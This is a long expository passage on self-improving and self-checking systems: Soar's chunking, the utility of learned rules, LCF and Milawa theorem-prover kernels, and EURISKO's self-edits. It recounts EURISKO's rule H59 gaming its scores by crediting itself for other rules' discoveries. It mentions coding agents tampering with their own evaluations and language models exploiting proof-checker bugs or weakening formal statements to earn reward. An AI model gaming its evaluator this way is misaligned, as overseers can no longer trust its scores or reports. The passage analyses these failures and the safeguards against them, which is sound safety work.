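The current version of Soar's learning mechanism, explanation-based behavior summarization, records why each rule matched as well as what it matched. Earlier versions recorded only particular values, so an agent doing subtraction learned separate rules for particular digits. The current version keeps the variables and constraints from the original rules, such as "this digit is smaller than that one". The same arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 and 8 in Soar 9.6. Each of those 8 rules covers many more cases, so a missing condition in one of them could do more damage.

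Laird writes that the new design ensures that chunks are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. The manual more cautiously says that Soar could in theory detect nearly all the known causes of incorrect chunks, but version 9.6.0 has only one optional correctness filter. This filter rejects chunks whose reasoning tested for a local absence, and it is off by default. Many agents use such tests harmlessly, and in some of them the filter would block all learning.

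Soar does not learn a rule if the reasoning depended on an operator chosen at random or by numeric preferences, because the same substate might produce a different result next time. This limits how chunking can combine with reinforcement learning. Laird plans to allow such rules once the agent has enough experience to make them very probably correct.

Given these gaps, people remain an important check. Chunking is off by default, and a designer can choose to enable it for only certain substates. A user can list every chunk, make Soar pause after each new one, and trace the rule firings that produced it. But if nobody inspects a chunk, Soar uses it without first testing it on other situations.

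### Rules that cost more than they save

A correct chunk can also slow the agent down, because Soar has to match its rules against working memory and some take a lot of computation to match. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom studied this problem under the name "expensive chunks".

Suppose every place on the robot's map has four exits, and the robot learns a rule from finding a route of five moves. In the substate, good preferences may have led it along that route without trying others. The learned rule contains conditions for the five connections but not the preferences that guided the search, so matching it could mean checking up to 4⁵ = 1,024 candidate routes. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) identify this loss of search control as one way learning can slow a system down. They use the term "utility problem" for the general difficulty of a system taking longer after learning than before.

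*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* attributes the excessive computation required by Soar's learned rules to information lost when the system converts its reasoning into a rule. A modified learner keeps this information, and using one of its rules provably never takes more computation than the problem solving that the rule replaces. This guarantee doesn't settle whether a rule is worth keeping, since that also depends on how often the rule applies.

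PRODIGY, a planning system from the same period, had a test for this. It learned control rules by explaining its own successes and failures in search. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, set out the principle that the total benefit of control knowledge must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. Steven Minton then studied the learning component in a 1988 book, which Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, considered an excellent example of empirical research. His utility test can be written as

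utility = average saving × frequency of use − average matching cost.

Suppose a rule saves 200 ms when it applies, applies in 1% of cycles and costs 3 ms to match every time. Its utility is

200 · 0.01 − 3 = −1 ms per cycle,

so the system should delete it. The rule would break even if it applied in 1.5% of cycles. Russell and Wefald's value of computation concerns a single computation, while Minton's test averages over many problems, so the choice of problems matters. If the same rule applied in 5% of the training cycles, it would score 7 ms and survive, then lose 1 ms per cycle in an environment where it applied only 1% of the time.

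The score also depends on which other rules the system has. *COMPOSER*, which describes a learning method designed in response to deficiencies in PRODIGY's, defines a rule's utility relative to the planner that receives it. Suppose two rules each save the same 200 ms of search in the same 4% of cycles and take 3 ms to match in every cycle. Either rule alone saves an average of 8 ms of search per cycle, for a net gain of 5 ms. Adding the other saves no more search but doubles the matching time to 6 ms, so the net gain falls to 2 ms. A system that tests each rule separately will accept both, because each shows a gain on its own.

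PRODIGY's success also depended on the kind of problem. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, PRODIGY's learning relied on finding nonrecursive explanations of its own behaviour. The proof that Ann is Cat's ancestor shows why recursion is difficult. A rule learned from that proof covers two generations, and a longer family line needs another rule with more conditions to match. The paper also predicts that a program that analyses the problem definition in advance, without learning from examples, can match PRODIGY's performance in some cases.

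None of these utility calculations measures whether a rule gives the right answer. Suppose the robot's faulty chunk saves 200 ms in 10% of cycles and takes 3 ms to match in every cycle. Its utility is 17 ms per cycle, which is an excellent score. If all the training took place on dry floors, the robot's success rate won't reveal the fault either.

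## Theorem provers that add inference rules without losing soundness

Soar starts using a new chunk as soon as it has learned it. Designers of interactive theorem provers can't be so relaxed. People use these programs to write and check formal proofs, often about hardware or software, and one bad inference rule can make every later proof worthless. Yet users keep wanting new rules, because proofs in tiny steps are tedious. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, distinguished three ways to extend a prover:

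- The supplier adds the new rule to the prover's basic rules.
- A user writes a program that carries out the new rule as a series of basic steps.
- A user proves, within the existing prover, that the code for the new rule is correct, and then adds the code.

Harrison had some sympathy for adding rules directly, since a prover with many shortcuts may expose bugs in a design sooner. But he warned that "obviously sound" extensions often turn out to be unsound, and anyone who adds one is no longer using the prover that other people trust.

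### The LCF kernel

In the mid-1970s, Robin Milner and his research assistants built Edinburgh LCF, a prover that reduces every new rule to basic steps. Its kernel is a small set of functions, one for each basic inference rule, and only these functions can create an object of the type "theorem". The rest of the prover is written in the same programming language, ML, whose type system rejects any other attempt to create such an object. Every theorem object must therefore have been derived by the basic rules.

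The size of the kernel depends on the logic. HOL, a later prover of this kind, has 8 basic rules, while Nuprl has well over a hundred. The related prover HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines.

Outside the kernel, users can write any code they like. A tactic is a program that takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a function that should turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. It can guess, search or call another program. Tactics are a control strategy that the theorem type forces to be sound, whereas Socrates let users write unsound strategies.

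### A tactic with a mistake in it

Suppose the two facts and the two ancestor rules from the example of Ann, Bob and Cat are axioms, and a programmer writes a tactic that applies R1 in the wrong direction. Given the goal parent(ann, cat), the tactic proposes the subgoal ancestor(ann, cat). The user proves this subgoal, so the system now has a theorem that Ann is Cat's ancestor.

The tactic then has to turn this theorem into one about parents. It calls the kernel function for modus ponens, which takes "P implies Q" and P and returns Q. It supplies R1, in the form "parent(ann, cat) implies ancestor(ann, cat)", as the first argument and ancestor(ann, cat) as the second. Because the second argument is Q instead of P, the function raises an error and creates no theorem, so the mistake only wastes the user's time. When the same mistake was an inference rule, it let the system conclude that Ann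 was Cat's parent.

Another tactic might try R2 first and recurse forever, which also produces no theorem. A tactic could also return a correct theorem that differs from the goal, such as ancestor(ann, bob), so the prover has to compare the result with the goal. None of these bugs can produce a false theorem from true axioms, so, as Harrison notes, users don't have to verify their own tactics.

The guarantee depends on the axioms, since a false one such as parent(bob, dan) still leads to false theorems. It also depends on the ML system, since a bug in the type checker might let other code create a theorem without proving it. One remedy is to record every basic step and have a separate, simpler program check the record. In 1993, Wai Wong modified HOL to keep such a record.

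### The cost of reducing everything to basic steps

Critics of LCF argued that this design would be too slow for large proofs. Harrison looked for theory or case studies to support this claim and found none. Much of the work of finding a proof is search, which needs no inferences from the kernel. A program may look through millions of formulas before it finds a contradiction, but the path to that contradiction is usually short, and only the path has to go through the kernel. Factoring a polynomial is similar, because finding the factors is hard but checking them by multiplication is easy.

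Harrison chose a deliberately difficult test, implementing binary decision diagrams in HOL. These diagrams are compact representations of logical formulas, often used to check hardware designs. They rely on shared data structures, and there is no efficient way to check their results afterwards. His version ran about 40 times slower than one written directly in ML, which he considered significant but not outrageous.

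The slowdown may be worse for arithmetic, because HOL has to carry out a series of inferences to add two whole numbers, which a processor can do in one instruction. ProofPower, a related prover, treats the addition of numerals as a basic rule. This makes arithmetic faster but adds to the code that users have to trust.

### Proving that a new rule is safe

The alternative is reflection, in which the prover reasons about its own proof procedures and then uses the result. Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, an early version, let users attach code to the symbols of a theory but did not check that code, so a user could attach a procedure that simplified 1 + 1 to 1. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore added a check to their prover NQTHM in 1981. Before using a new simplifier, NQTHM had to prove that the simplified expression always had the same value as the original.

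Milawa extended this idea to the whole proof checker. Jared Davis (not the Davis who built TEIRESIAS) created it for his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define the original checker, Level 1. A Level 1 proof is a tree of steps, each containing a formula, the name of a basic rule and proofs of the premises the rule needs. The checker tests every step.

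The rest of the kernel processes commands. One of them, "switch", replaces the current checker with a function that the user has written. The user must first prove a formula about the new checker, the fidelity claim:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is some p such that Level 1 accepts p as a proof and p has the same conclusion as x.

Both checkers must use the same axioms and the same earlier theorems. The claim always refers to Level 1, even after the prover has reached a higher level, but the current checker checks the proof of the claim.

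### From Level 1 to Level 2

Level 2 adds 26 rules of propositional logic. One of them allows the step from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 needs three lines for this:

1. A or B (given)
2. not-A or A (an instance of a basic rule)
3. B or A (by the cut rule, which combines "A or B" and "not-A or C" into "B or C", with A in place of C)

Level 2 needs only one step. Its code checks that the new formula is the old one with its two halves swapped.

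To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function, which he called a builder, that constructs the three-line proof for any A and B. He then proved that its output has the structure of a proof, that it ends in the right formula, and that Level 1 accepts it whenever Level 1 accepts the proof of "A or B". He did the same for the other new rules. If the premises of a step have Level 1 proofs, so does its conclusion, and applying this to each step up through the tree proves the fidelity claim.

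The complete proof contained 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems, about 80% of which were general groundwork, and took up 1.7 GB. Once Level 1 had accepted it, the kernel could switch to Level 2, where the prover no longer needs to construct the longer proofs. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that Davis proved the longer proofs exist, so nobody has to generate them.

Suppose the new checker also contained a bad rule, which concludes A from "A or B". No builder could turn that step into a Level 1 proof for every A and B, so the fidelity claim would be false. A sound Level 1 would never accept a proof of it, and the kernel would not switch to the new checker. This would catch the error before anybody used the rule, whereas people usually discover a bad chunk in Soar only after it has misfired.

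The test covers only soundness. A checker that rejects every proof would pass, because it never accepts a formula that Level 1 couldn't prove. Davis and Myreen call such a replacement perfectly safe but useless. People still have to decide which rules are worth adding.

### Eleven levels and what they save

Davis originally hoped to verify all of Milawa's tactics with Level 1 proofs, but those proofs became overwhelmingly large, so he used a series of 11 checkers. Each checker shortens the proofs for later levels and is simple enough for the level before it to verify. The full series required 13,563 theorems.

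Milawa's strongest prover found these proofs itself. According to the ACL2 manual page *Milawa*, it wrote the proofs for Level 2 in a form that Level 1 could check, then the proofs for the next checker in a form that Level 2 could check, and so on. As with a tactic, nobody had to trust the strongest prover, because a checker verified the proofs it produced.

Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one example, a proof about Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions. They tried to construct it at every level and succeeded at all but the first. These are some of the results:

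| Level | Rules added at this level | Time to build (seconds) | Size (million Lisp pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules | Failed | – | – |
| 2 | Propositional logic | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later rules | 2,279 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Tracking of assumptions | 2,157 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
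| 11 | All remaining tactics | 8 | 27 | 163 |

The attempt to check the proof at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11, checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes, a factor of about 190, although Level 5 was slower than Level 4. Davis and Myreen decline to give a general figure because the gain depends on which rules a proof uses.

The factor of 190 doesn't show that reflection beats the LCF design. Milawa's basic logic makes proofs unusually long, and Davis and Myreen grant that proofs in the logic of HOL are likely to be much shorter. LCF provers can also discard intermediate steps, whereas Milawa's proof objects have to exist in full. Years earlier, Harrison had criticized arguments for reflection on related grounds, because they started from an artificially weak logic. A fair test would run the same large proofs in a well-written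 LCF prover.

### What the fidelity claim leaves out

The fidelity claim is that the new checker accepts only conclusions that have a Level 1 proof. It doesn't guarantee that Level 1's conclusions are true. If Level 1 were unsound, all the higher levels could inherit the fault and still satisfy their fidelity claims.

A prover would make a much stronger claim if it asserted, about its own system and for every formula φ,

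if φ is provable, then φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that for every φ. Milawa avoids the obstacle because the fidelity claim has a weaker conclusion:

if the new checker proves φ, then Level 1 can prove φ.

A switch leaves P, the set of provable statements, unchanged. It enlarges G, the set of statements the program actually reaches, because proofs that would have exhausted the computer's memory become short enough to check. A user who needs a new axiom that strengthens the logic cannot use the fidelity claim to justify it.

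Consistency alone doesn't justify the remaining step, from "a Level 1 proof exists" to accepting φ, as one of Harrison's examples shows. Let S be a consistent theory of arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "S is inconsistent" gives a theory that is still consistent. Yet this enlarged theory proves that a proof of a contradiction exists. If it also had a rule for accepting whatever it proves to be provable, the contradiction would become a theorem.

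The logic must therefore also be 1-consistent, meaning that whenever it proves that an object of some checkable kind exists, such an object really does exist. Harrison explains that the rule adds no new theorems if the logic has this property. For Milawa, a separate proof in HOL4, a current version of HOL, shows that the logic is sound for ordinary finite Lisp objects, so the Level 1 proofs described in the fidelity claim really exist.

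### Verification down to the machine code

Harrison also worried that the program a computer runs might not match the procedure described in logic. Unlike mathematical functions, programs have finite memory, errors and awkward rules of evaluation. In 1995 he found that every existing use of reflection turned the procedure into a program by translating its syntax, without a complete formal justification.

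Milawa has the same gap. A fidelity claim is about the mathematical definition of a checker, but after the switch the kernel runs a compiled Lisp function. The kernel creates both from the same definition and prevents users from redefining its own functions. In 2014, Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, an earlier paper with the same title as the 2015 article, reported a proof in HOL4 that this arrangement works. It has three parts:

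- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The source code of the kernel follows that logic, including when it switches checkers.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system written to run Milawa, executes the source code correctly on a model of an x86 processor.

Together these imply that Milawa, running on Jitawa, prints a formula as a theorem only if the formula is true in the logic's intended meaning. The theorem allows any run to stop with an error message, so a program that always stopped immediately with an error would also satisfy it. Davis and Myreen therefore ran the complete series of switches, which finished without an error in five days. This took about eight times as long as on a leading unverified Lisp system.

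The work found two minor bugs in the kernel but no soundness bugs. The kernel's initial table of functions had a harmless omission, and the kernel accepted definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both mistakes were in the printed dissertation, where many careful readers had missed them. Until then, trust in Level 1 had depended on people reading a short program, so even these small bugs are useful evidence about how well such reading catches mistakes.

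Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years, and Davis and Myreen expected the same job to be considerably harder for a mainstream prover. They note that a sceptic could still doubt HOL4, the computer that ran it, the model of the processor, the operating system, and the definitions in the final theorem. The switch command replaces only the checker, so the rest of the kernel remains a protected core. Changing that core or Jitawa would require people to revise the HOL4 proof.

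### How far people trust kernels now

Many widely used tools have weaker guarantees than Milawa. Davis and Myreen note that PVS and ACL2, the prover on which Davis modelled Milawa, rely mainly on testing and code review. Such tools are usually reliable but have sometimes had soundness bugs. Small kernels reduce this risk but do not remove it. When Joakim von Wright wrote a formal description of HOL proofs inside HOL, he found a few errors and obscurities in the logical core.

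The Lean theorem prover separates proof search from checking. Its tactics produce a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks. Other programs can check it again, including Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself, and nanoda, written in Rust. A programming error in one checker is unlikely to occur in all of them, so agreement among them is good evidence that a proof follows Lean's rules. However, they can't detect a flaw in the rules themselves, because they all implement the same logic.

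Some theorem prover features add to the code that users have to trust. Lean's "native_decide" tactic compiles a yes-or-no calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This can be far faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but a bug in the compiler could let Lean accept a false theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which shows whether its proof used the compiler in this way, but a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the file may not know to check. ACL2 has a comparable feature that lets it trust outside tools, such as programs that solve large logic problems.

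Kernels have become more important as language models write more proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs for five of that year's six problems. Like tactics, these systems may produce wrong output, but people can still rely on the proofs that the kernel accepts.

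The kernel also needs to be more reliable when AI models write the proofs. If developers reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, the kernel is part of the evaluator, and training will reinforce any trick that gets a bad proof accepted. The model could repeatedly earn reward from a soundness bug that no human user would ever encounter. For this use, it makes sense to forbid compiled calculations and new axioms, and to run a second checker outside the model's control.

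### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel certifies that a formula follows from the axioms and definitions, but it can't check whether the formula expresses what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants to verify a program that sorts lists and states the requirement as "the output is always in increasing order", forgetting to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the stated requirement. The kernel and every independent checker will accept a proof of this, because the proof is correct.

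The same kind of error can go unnoticed in a definition. For example, somebody might define "ancestor" using R1 alone and so leave out grandparents. Davis and Myreen admit a similar doubt about their own result, since a mistake in their HOL4 definition of truth could mean that they haven't proved quite what they intended.

For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof worked on them. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, it may make the statement easier than the original problem, by accident or because training rewards finished proofs. The kernel can't check whether the statement matches the original problem, so somebody who understands the problem has to read the statement and every definition it uses. This is usually much less text than the proof.

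## EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules

Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 and developed it at Stanford University. Unlike Milawa, which needs a proof before it will use a new checker, EURISKO used new rules without proof and scored them by how useful they seemed. Its rules could also edit the program's code, including the code that kept the scores. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes what the program discovered and several ways it damaged itself.

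### Why AM ran out of discoveries

EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. According to *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980), AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, rules of thumb for inventing concepts and judging whether they were interesting. One heuristic took any function of two similar arguments and examined the case where the arguments were equal, which turned multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. AM used such rules to reach the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

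AM then began producing mostly poor concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat a few years later, reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10% after about 200 discoveries. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets no longer suited number theory, and that the program had to find new ones as it went along. So he stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, which let them operate on each other.

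### Concepts, slots and scores

Each concept in EURISKO is a frame, a record with named slots. One frame describes the energy gun, a weapon in a space war game called Traveller. Its Worth slot, on a scale from 0 to 1000, started at 500 and dropped to 100 after many simulated battles showed that thick armour makes a ship immune to energy guns. Another slot, MyWorth, scores how useful the record itself has been to the program. It fell from 500 to 400 when EURISKO spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and found none.

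In EURISKO's record for a gun, a slot called Creator would contain the name of the gun's inventor, while MyCreator contains the name of the person or heuristic that created the record. The prefix "My" clearly separates statements about the record from statements about the gun, much as van Harmelen separated instructions about rules from instructions about blood tests. But EURISKO did not restrict access by level, so a heuristic could write to either kind of slot.

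EURISKO kept an agenda for each topic, such as games or number theory, with tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. It ran in a loop, selecting something, executing it, and then carrying out a post-mortem. The same loop operated at three scales, choosing first a topic, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic for the task. In each task's post-mortem, EURISKO recorded how long the task took and how many rules succeeded. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

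Lenat stored this loop as a frame too, so the program could edit it. In the draft *Overview of EURISKO*, Lenat's collaborator Greiner (1981) explained that changing a "<" to a ">" would make the program choose its least interesting task instead of its most interesting. That edit is as easy as swapping Genesereth's axioms for depth-first and breadth-first search. Greiner also admitted that users were still making almost all the significant changes.

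With the loop in this form, EURISKO could explain what it was doing, spot a rule whose quick preliminary test took longer than its thorough one, and recognize a likely infinite loop when a function ran far beyond its usual time. All three abilities depend on reading the control code or keeping records about it. The original purpose had been to let EURISKO rewrite that code, but Lenat reported that this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

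### Rules about rules

Lenat had argued in 1980 that a system need not separate heuristics about heuristics from heuristics about a subject. One of his examples was a rule for specializing anything complex by replacing the part that uses the most resources with several more specialized versions. The rule works on a laboratory procedure, a mathematical function or another heuristic, and perhaps on itself. TEIRESIAS had kept its meta-rules apart from its rules about infections, but EURISKO had one body of rules for everything.

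EURISKO later defined a category of metarules anyway, "unfortunately for my philosophy", as Lenat put it. It created the category mainly on what he called aesthetic grounds, and kept it because, in its records, running a metarule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on domain concepts.

The war game shows the reason. If a simulated battle takes ten minutes, the program can test a ship design in ten minutes, but testing a new rule for designing ships may require creating and testing a dozen designs, which takes two hours. A program with a fixed amount of computing time can therefore test far fewer changes to its rules than to its designs, although a bad rule can spoil many designs. The new category recorded this difference in testing time but did not restrict anything, so every metarule could still work at both levels.

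### A bad edit that did little harm

EURISKO had used one rule, H12, successfully many times, and it had another rule for generalizing whatever had succeeded often. Like other rules, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower test for whether it really was. EURISKO generalized the quick test by changing its AND to an OR. If the quick test had been "the task concerns a ship and there is time left", the new version would have accepted any task while time remained.

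The altered rule passed the quick test much more often. But the slower test still rejected the extra cases, and the quick test took about as long as before, so the edit gained nothing. EURISKO deleted the altered rule and wrote several new ones, each of which would have stopped the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic;
- never generalize the quick relevance test of a heuristic;
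- never change the main connective in a slot.

Most of these rules were probably wrong or too extreme, so EURISKO followed each one with only some probability and kept detailed records of the results. Eventually the first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

This is the best-behaved self-change that Lenat described. The slower test limited the damage, and the program's records could show that the edit had no benefit. It also mattered that the program adopted the new rules only tentatively. The ban on changing connectives would have blocked useful edits, such as turning an OR into an AND, and a program that always obeyed the ban would never have discovered this by trying one. Soar's overgeneral chunks cause a similar problem when they prevent the impasse that would have made the agent reconsider.

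### Faster code that was wrong

EURISKO also had frames for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp it ran in, and for about half of its own functions. The Interlisp functions included EQUAL, which checks whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which checks whether they are the same object in memory. If a program has stored the list (ann bob) in two places, EQUAL treats the copies as the same and EQ does not.

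By collecting examples, EURISKO inferred that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. It then tried running EQ first and falling back on EQUAL, and found that this was faster. The speedup surprised Lenat. It was caused by a small bug in Interlisp, which was fixed immediately.

EURISKO next looked for places in its own code where it could swap EQUAL and EQ. Replacing EQUAL with EQ saves time but makes a comparison stricter. Lenat reported that most of these replacements were "downright bugs", and that most swaps in the other direction were useless. A few edits improved the code.

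As with PRODIGY's utility test, a gain in speed doesn't show that an edit is correct. For example, a function might check whether a conjecture is already on file before adding it. With EQ in place of EQUAL, it would no longer recognize a separate copy of the same conjecture and would file it again. EURISKO did form a category of fast but dangerous functions, which included EQ and NCONC. NCONC joins two lists by altering the first instead of copying it. Lenat considered this category useful for human programmers.

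Some of EURISKO's edits threatened the whole running system. After it had developed the concept of an atom, Lisp's basic indivisible item, it began overwriting a part of atoms that Lisp relied on. Lenat found it hard to stop the program from doing this once it could.

### H59 takes the credit

H59 was one of the first rules EURISKO created, and its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. He monitored it and found that whenever any rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's version, H59 searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots.

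To see why this worked so well, suppose a rule earns 10 points for each valuable conjecture that carries its name, and 50 rules each find two such conjectures. Each of those rules earns 20 points. H59 finds none, but its name is on all 100, so it earns 1,000 points.

This type of failure is evaluator tampering: a system raises its score by altering the evaluator, or the records the evaluator uses, without doing better work. H59 altered the records. The formula that converted discoveries into Worth may have been entirely correct. False scores can then cause further trouble, because EURISKO preferred rules with higher Worth when other considerations were equal, and it also tried to generalize rules that appeared successful. Left alone, the program might have produced more rules like H59. (Coding agents built on language models have since tampered with their own evaluations too.)

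EURISKO generated many variations of its rules, and the scoring system favoured any variation that gained credit, regardless of how, so the failure did not require a plan to cheat. Lenat caught this rule because its score was almost the maximum. A rule that added its name to one conjecture in twenty might have had an ordinary score, giving him less reason to look at it.

### Why ordinary safeguards failed

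Lenat found this kind of tampering particularly difficult to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. If a programmer wrote a rule forbidding heuristics to credit themselves with other heuristics' work, that rule would be one more frame, and other rules could rewrite it, lower its score or delete it. Heuristics could also edit the function that writes to slots, so they could remove a check placed there, as well as any second check added to guard the first.

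If a random edit disables a safeguard, the rules that benefit will gain Worth, and the program will tend to keep them. This can happen even if no rule can identify the safeguard.

Lenat's solution was a small protected core, which he called a "meta-level". It ended the regress of checks much as the LCF kernel does in a theorem prover, although nobody had proved anything about its contents. He did not list the contents of the protected code or report how well it worked.

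Even with the scoring formula locked, H59 could still have added its name to the records and been rewarded for it. To prevent this, the protected code would also have to write the list of discoverers itself, based on which rule was running when each conjecture appeared, and stop other code from changing the list.

Even if rules couldn't alter the code that assigned credit, a rule could still earn a high score because the scoring standard was bad. It might produce a hundred trivial variants of one valuable conjecture, and the protected code, applying the standard correctly, would credit it with all of them.

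### A rule that deleted itself

During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO acquired a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and the deletions stopped when EURISKO happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate.

The outcome depended on the order of deletion. If a program has 101 machine-made rules, including the one that triggers the purge, and deletes them in random order, it will delete 50 others on average before it reaches that one. If it reaches that one last, it will lose everything it has learned about how to learn. A protected scoring system would not prevent this, because deleting poor rules is a normal part of the program's work. A saved copy of the rules would let people restore them, and a limit on the number of deletions in one run would give people time to notice the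 purge.

### Small slots and opaque code

AM could create useful mathematical concepts by making almost blind changes to short pieces of code. For example, its test for a set of sets was a few lines of Lisp that checked whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" produced a sensible new concept, a list of lists. Lenat came to think this worked because many mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such edits mostly stopped producing anything useful.

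Lenat's first attempts to apply the method to heuristics went even worse. Each heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, and many of these slots contained more than a page of code. Almost every change produced a useless or harmful rule. He compared a large program to an unstable equilibrium of thousands of parts, in which a random disturbance is likely to cause an error.

Breaking the heuristics into many smaller slots helped. Lenat noticed, for instance, that many rules printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved those instructions into it. As he and the program repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Simple edits then produced a high proportion of good rules again.

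Besides the difference in size, each slot came with expectations about its contents. Code in the ThenDefineNewConcepts slot, for example, was expected to create new frames, usually by copying an existing one with some changes, and to take about ten seconds for each. The program could use these expectations to judge which edits made sense. EURISKO succeeded at automatic programming only when it modified functions that Lenat had coded in this form.

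A slot can also record why a rule works. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of three rules that recommend lime for spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace it with lye in all three rules. Lye neutralizes all three acids, but with sulphuric acid the lime is also meant to form an insoluble compound that settles out, and the compound formed with lye dissolves. If each rule includes its justification, the program can limit the substitution to the two rules that only need the acid neutralized.

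EURISKO had to keep adding slots. When it worked on computer chips, its Parts slot filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so it divided the slot into separate ones for gates, wires and other components. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Good representation made edits more likely to work, but it did not make them safe. H59 put its own name in the slot that recorded who or what had made a discovery, although it had not made that discovery. The slot was meant for the names of people and heuristics, so the entry had the right form, and no check on its type or length would have caught the error.

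### What the tournament wins show

EURISKO's best-known success was in the game Traveller. Players designed a fleet with a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. After 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, some 10,000 simulated battles, it arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left EURISKO with 46 ships and its opponent with one. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

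The tournament was an evaluator that EURISKO could not edit. A rule like H59 could inflate its own Worth, but that would not sink an opponent's ships. The wins are therefore better evidence of skill than any score inside the program, though only of skill under that game's rules. One rule cut the crew of a damaged ship to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. Lenat readily agreed that the program had mostly found loopholes with little relevance to real ships, but he welcomed them because he wanted to win the game.

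The wins are weaker evidence about whether EURISKO could safely manage its own rules, because Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time. He deleted rules he considered invalid or undesirable before they could waste much more time, and rewarded those he liked. EURISKO proposed the unusual designs, but Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

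The second win is some evidence that the learned heuristics were useful. Lenat told Johnson that the final tournament rules for 1982 came out only a week or so before the event, which would have been too little time for the first year's search. One heuristic from 1981 favored values that were nearly but not quite extreme, and it quickly led to a ship that proved important in the second fleet. But that heuristic is about designing ships, and Lenat did not report running the program with its heuristics frozen, so nobody can tell from the tournaments how much it gained by changing the way it learned.

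EURISKO's results in mathematics were weaker. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. The program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

### Criticism, and the recovered code

AM's discoveries also depended partly on how people interpreted them. Ken Haase of MIT rebuilt parts of both programs, and his *Discovery Systems* (1987) examined how AM got from sets to numbers. A rule called CANONIZE converted collections of the same size into identical collections of a single repeated symbol, and Lenat named the result "Numbers". The rule recognized only a few patterns fixed in advance and could not work on the concepts it produced, so AM used it just once. Haase argued that a discovery program will stall unless it can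 use its new concepts to make further discoveries.

In 1984, the computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticized AM, arguing that its techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, an essay by a programmer, attributes some misunderstandings in later criticism to the informal pseudocode in Lenat's thesis. That explanation supports part of the complaint, since readers could not easily check what the program did. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because researchers had not run follow-up experiments to establish why it succeeded and failed.

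Lenat became more cautious over time. In the 1984 retrospective *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown acknowledged that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than expected and that they had only just begun to succeed. They also asked where the meaning of the discovered concepts resides. This question applies to AM's "Numbers", because part of that concept's meaning came from the person who named it.

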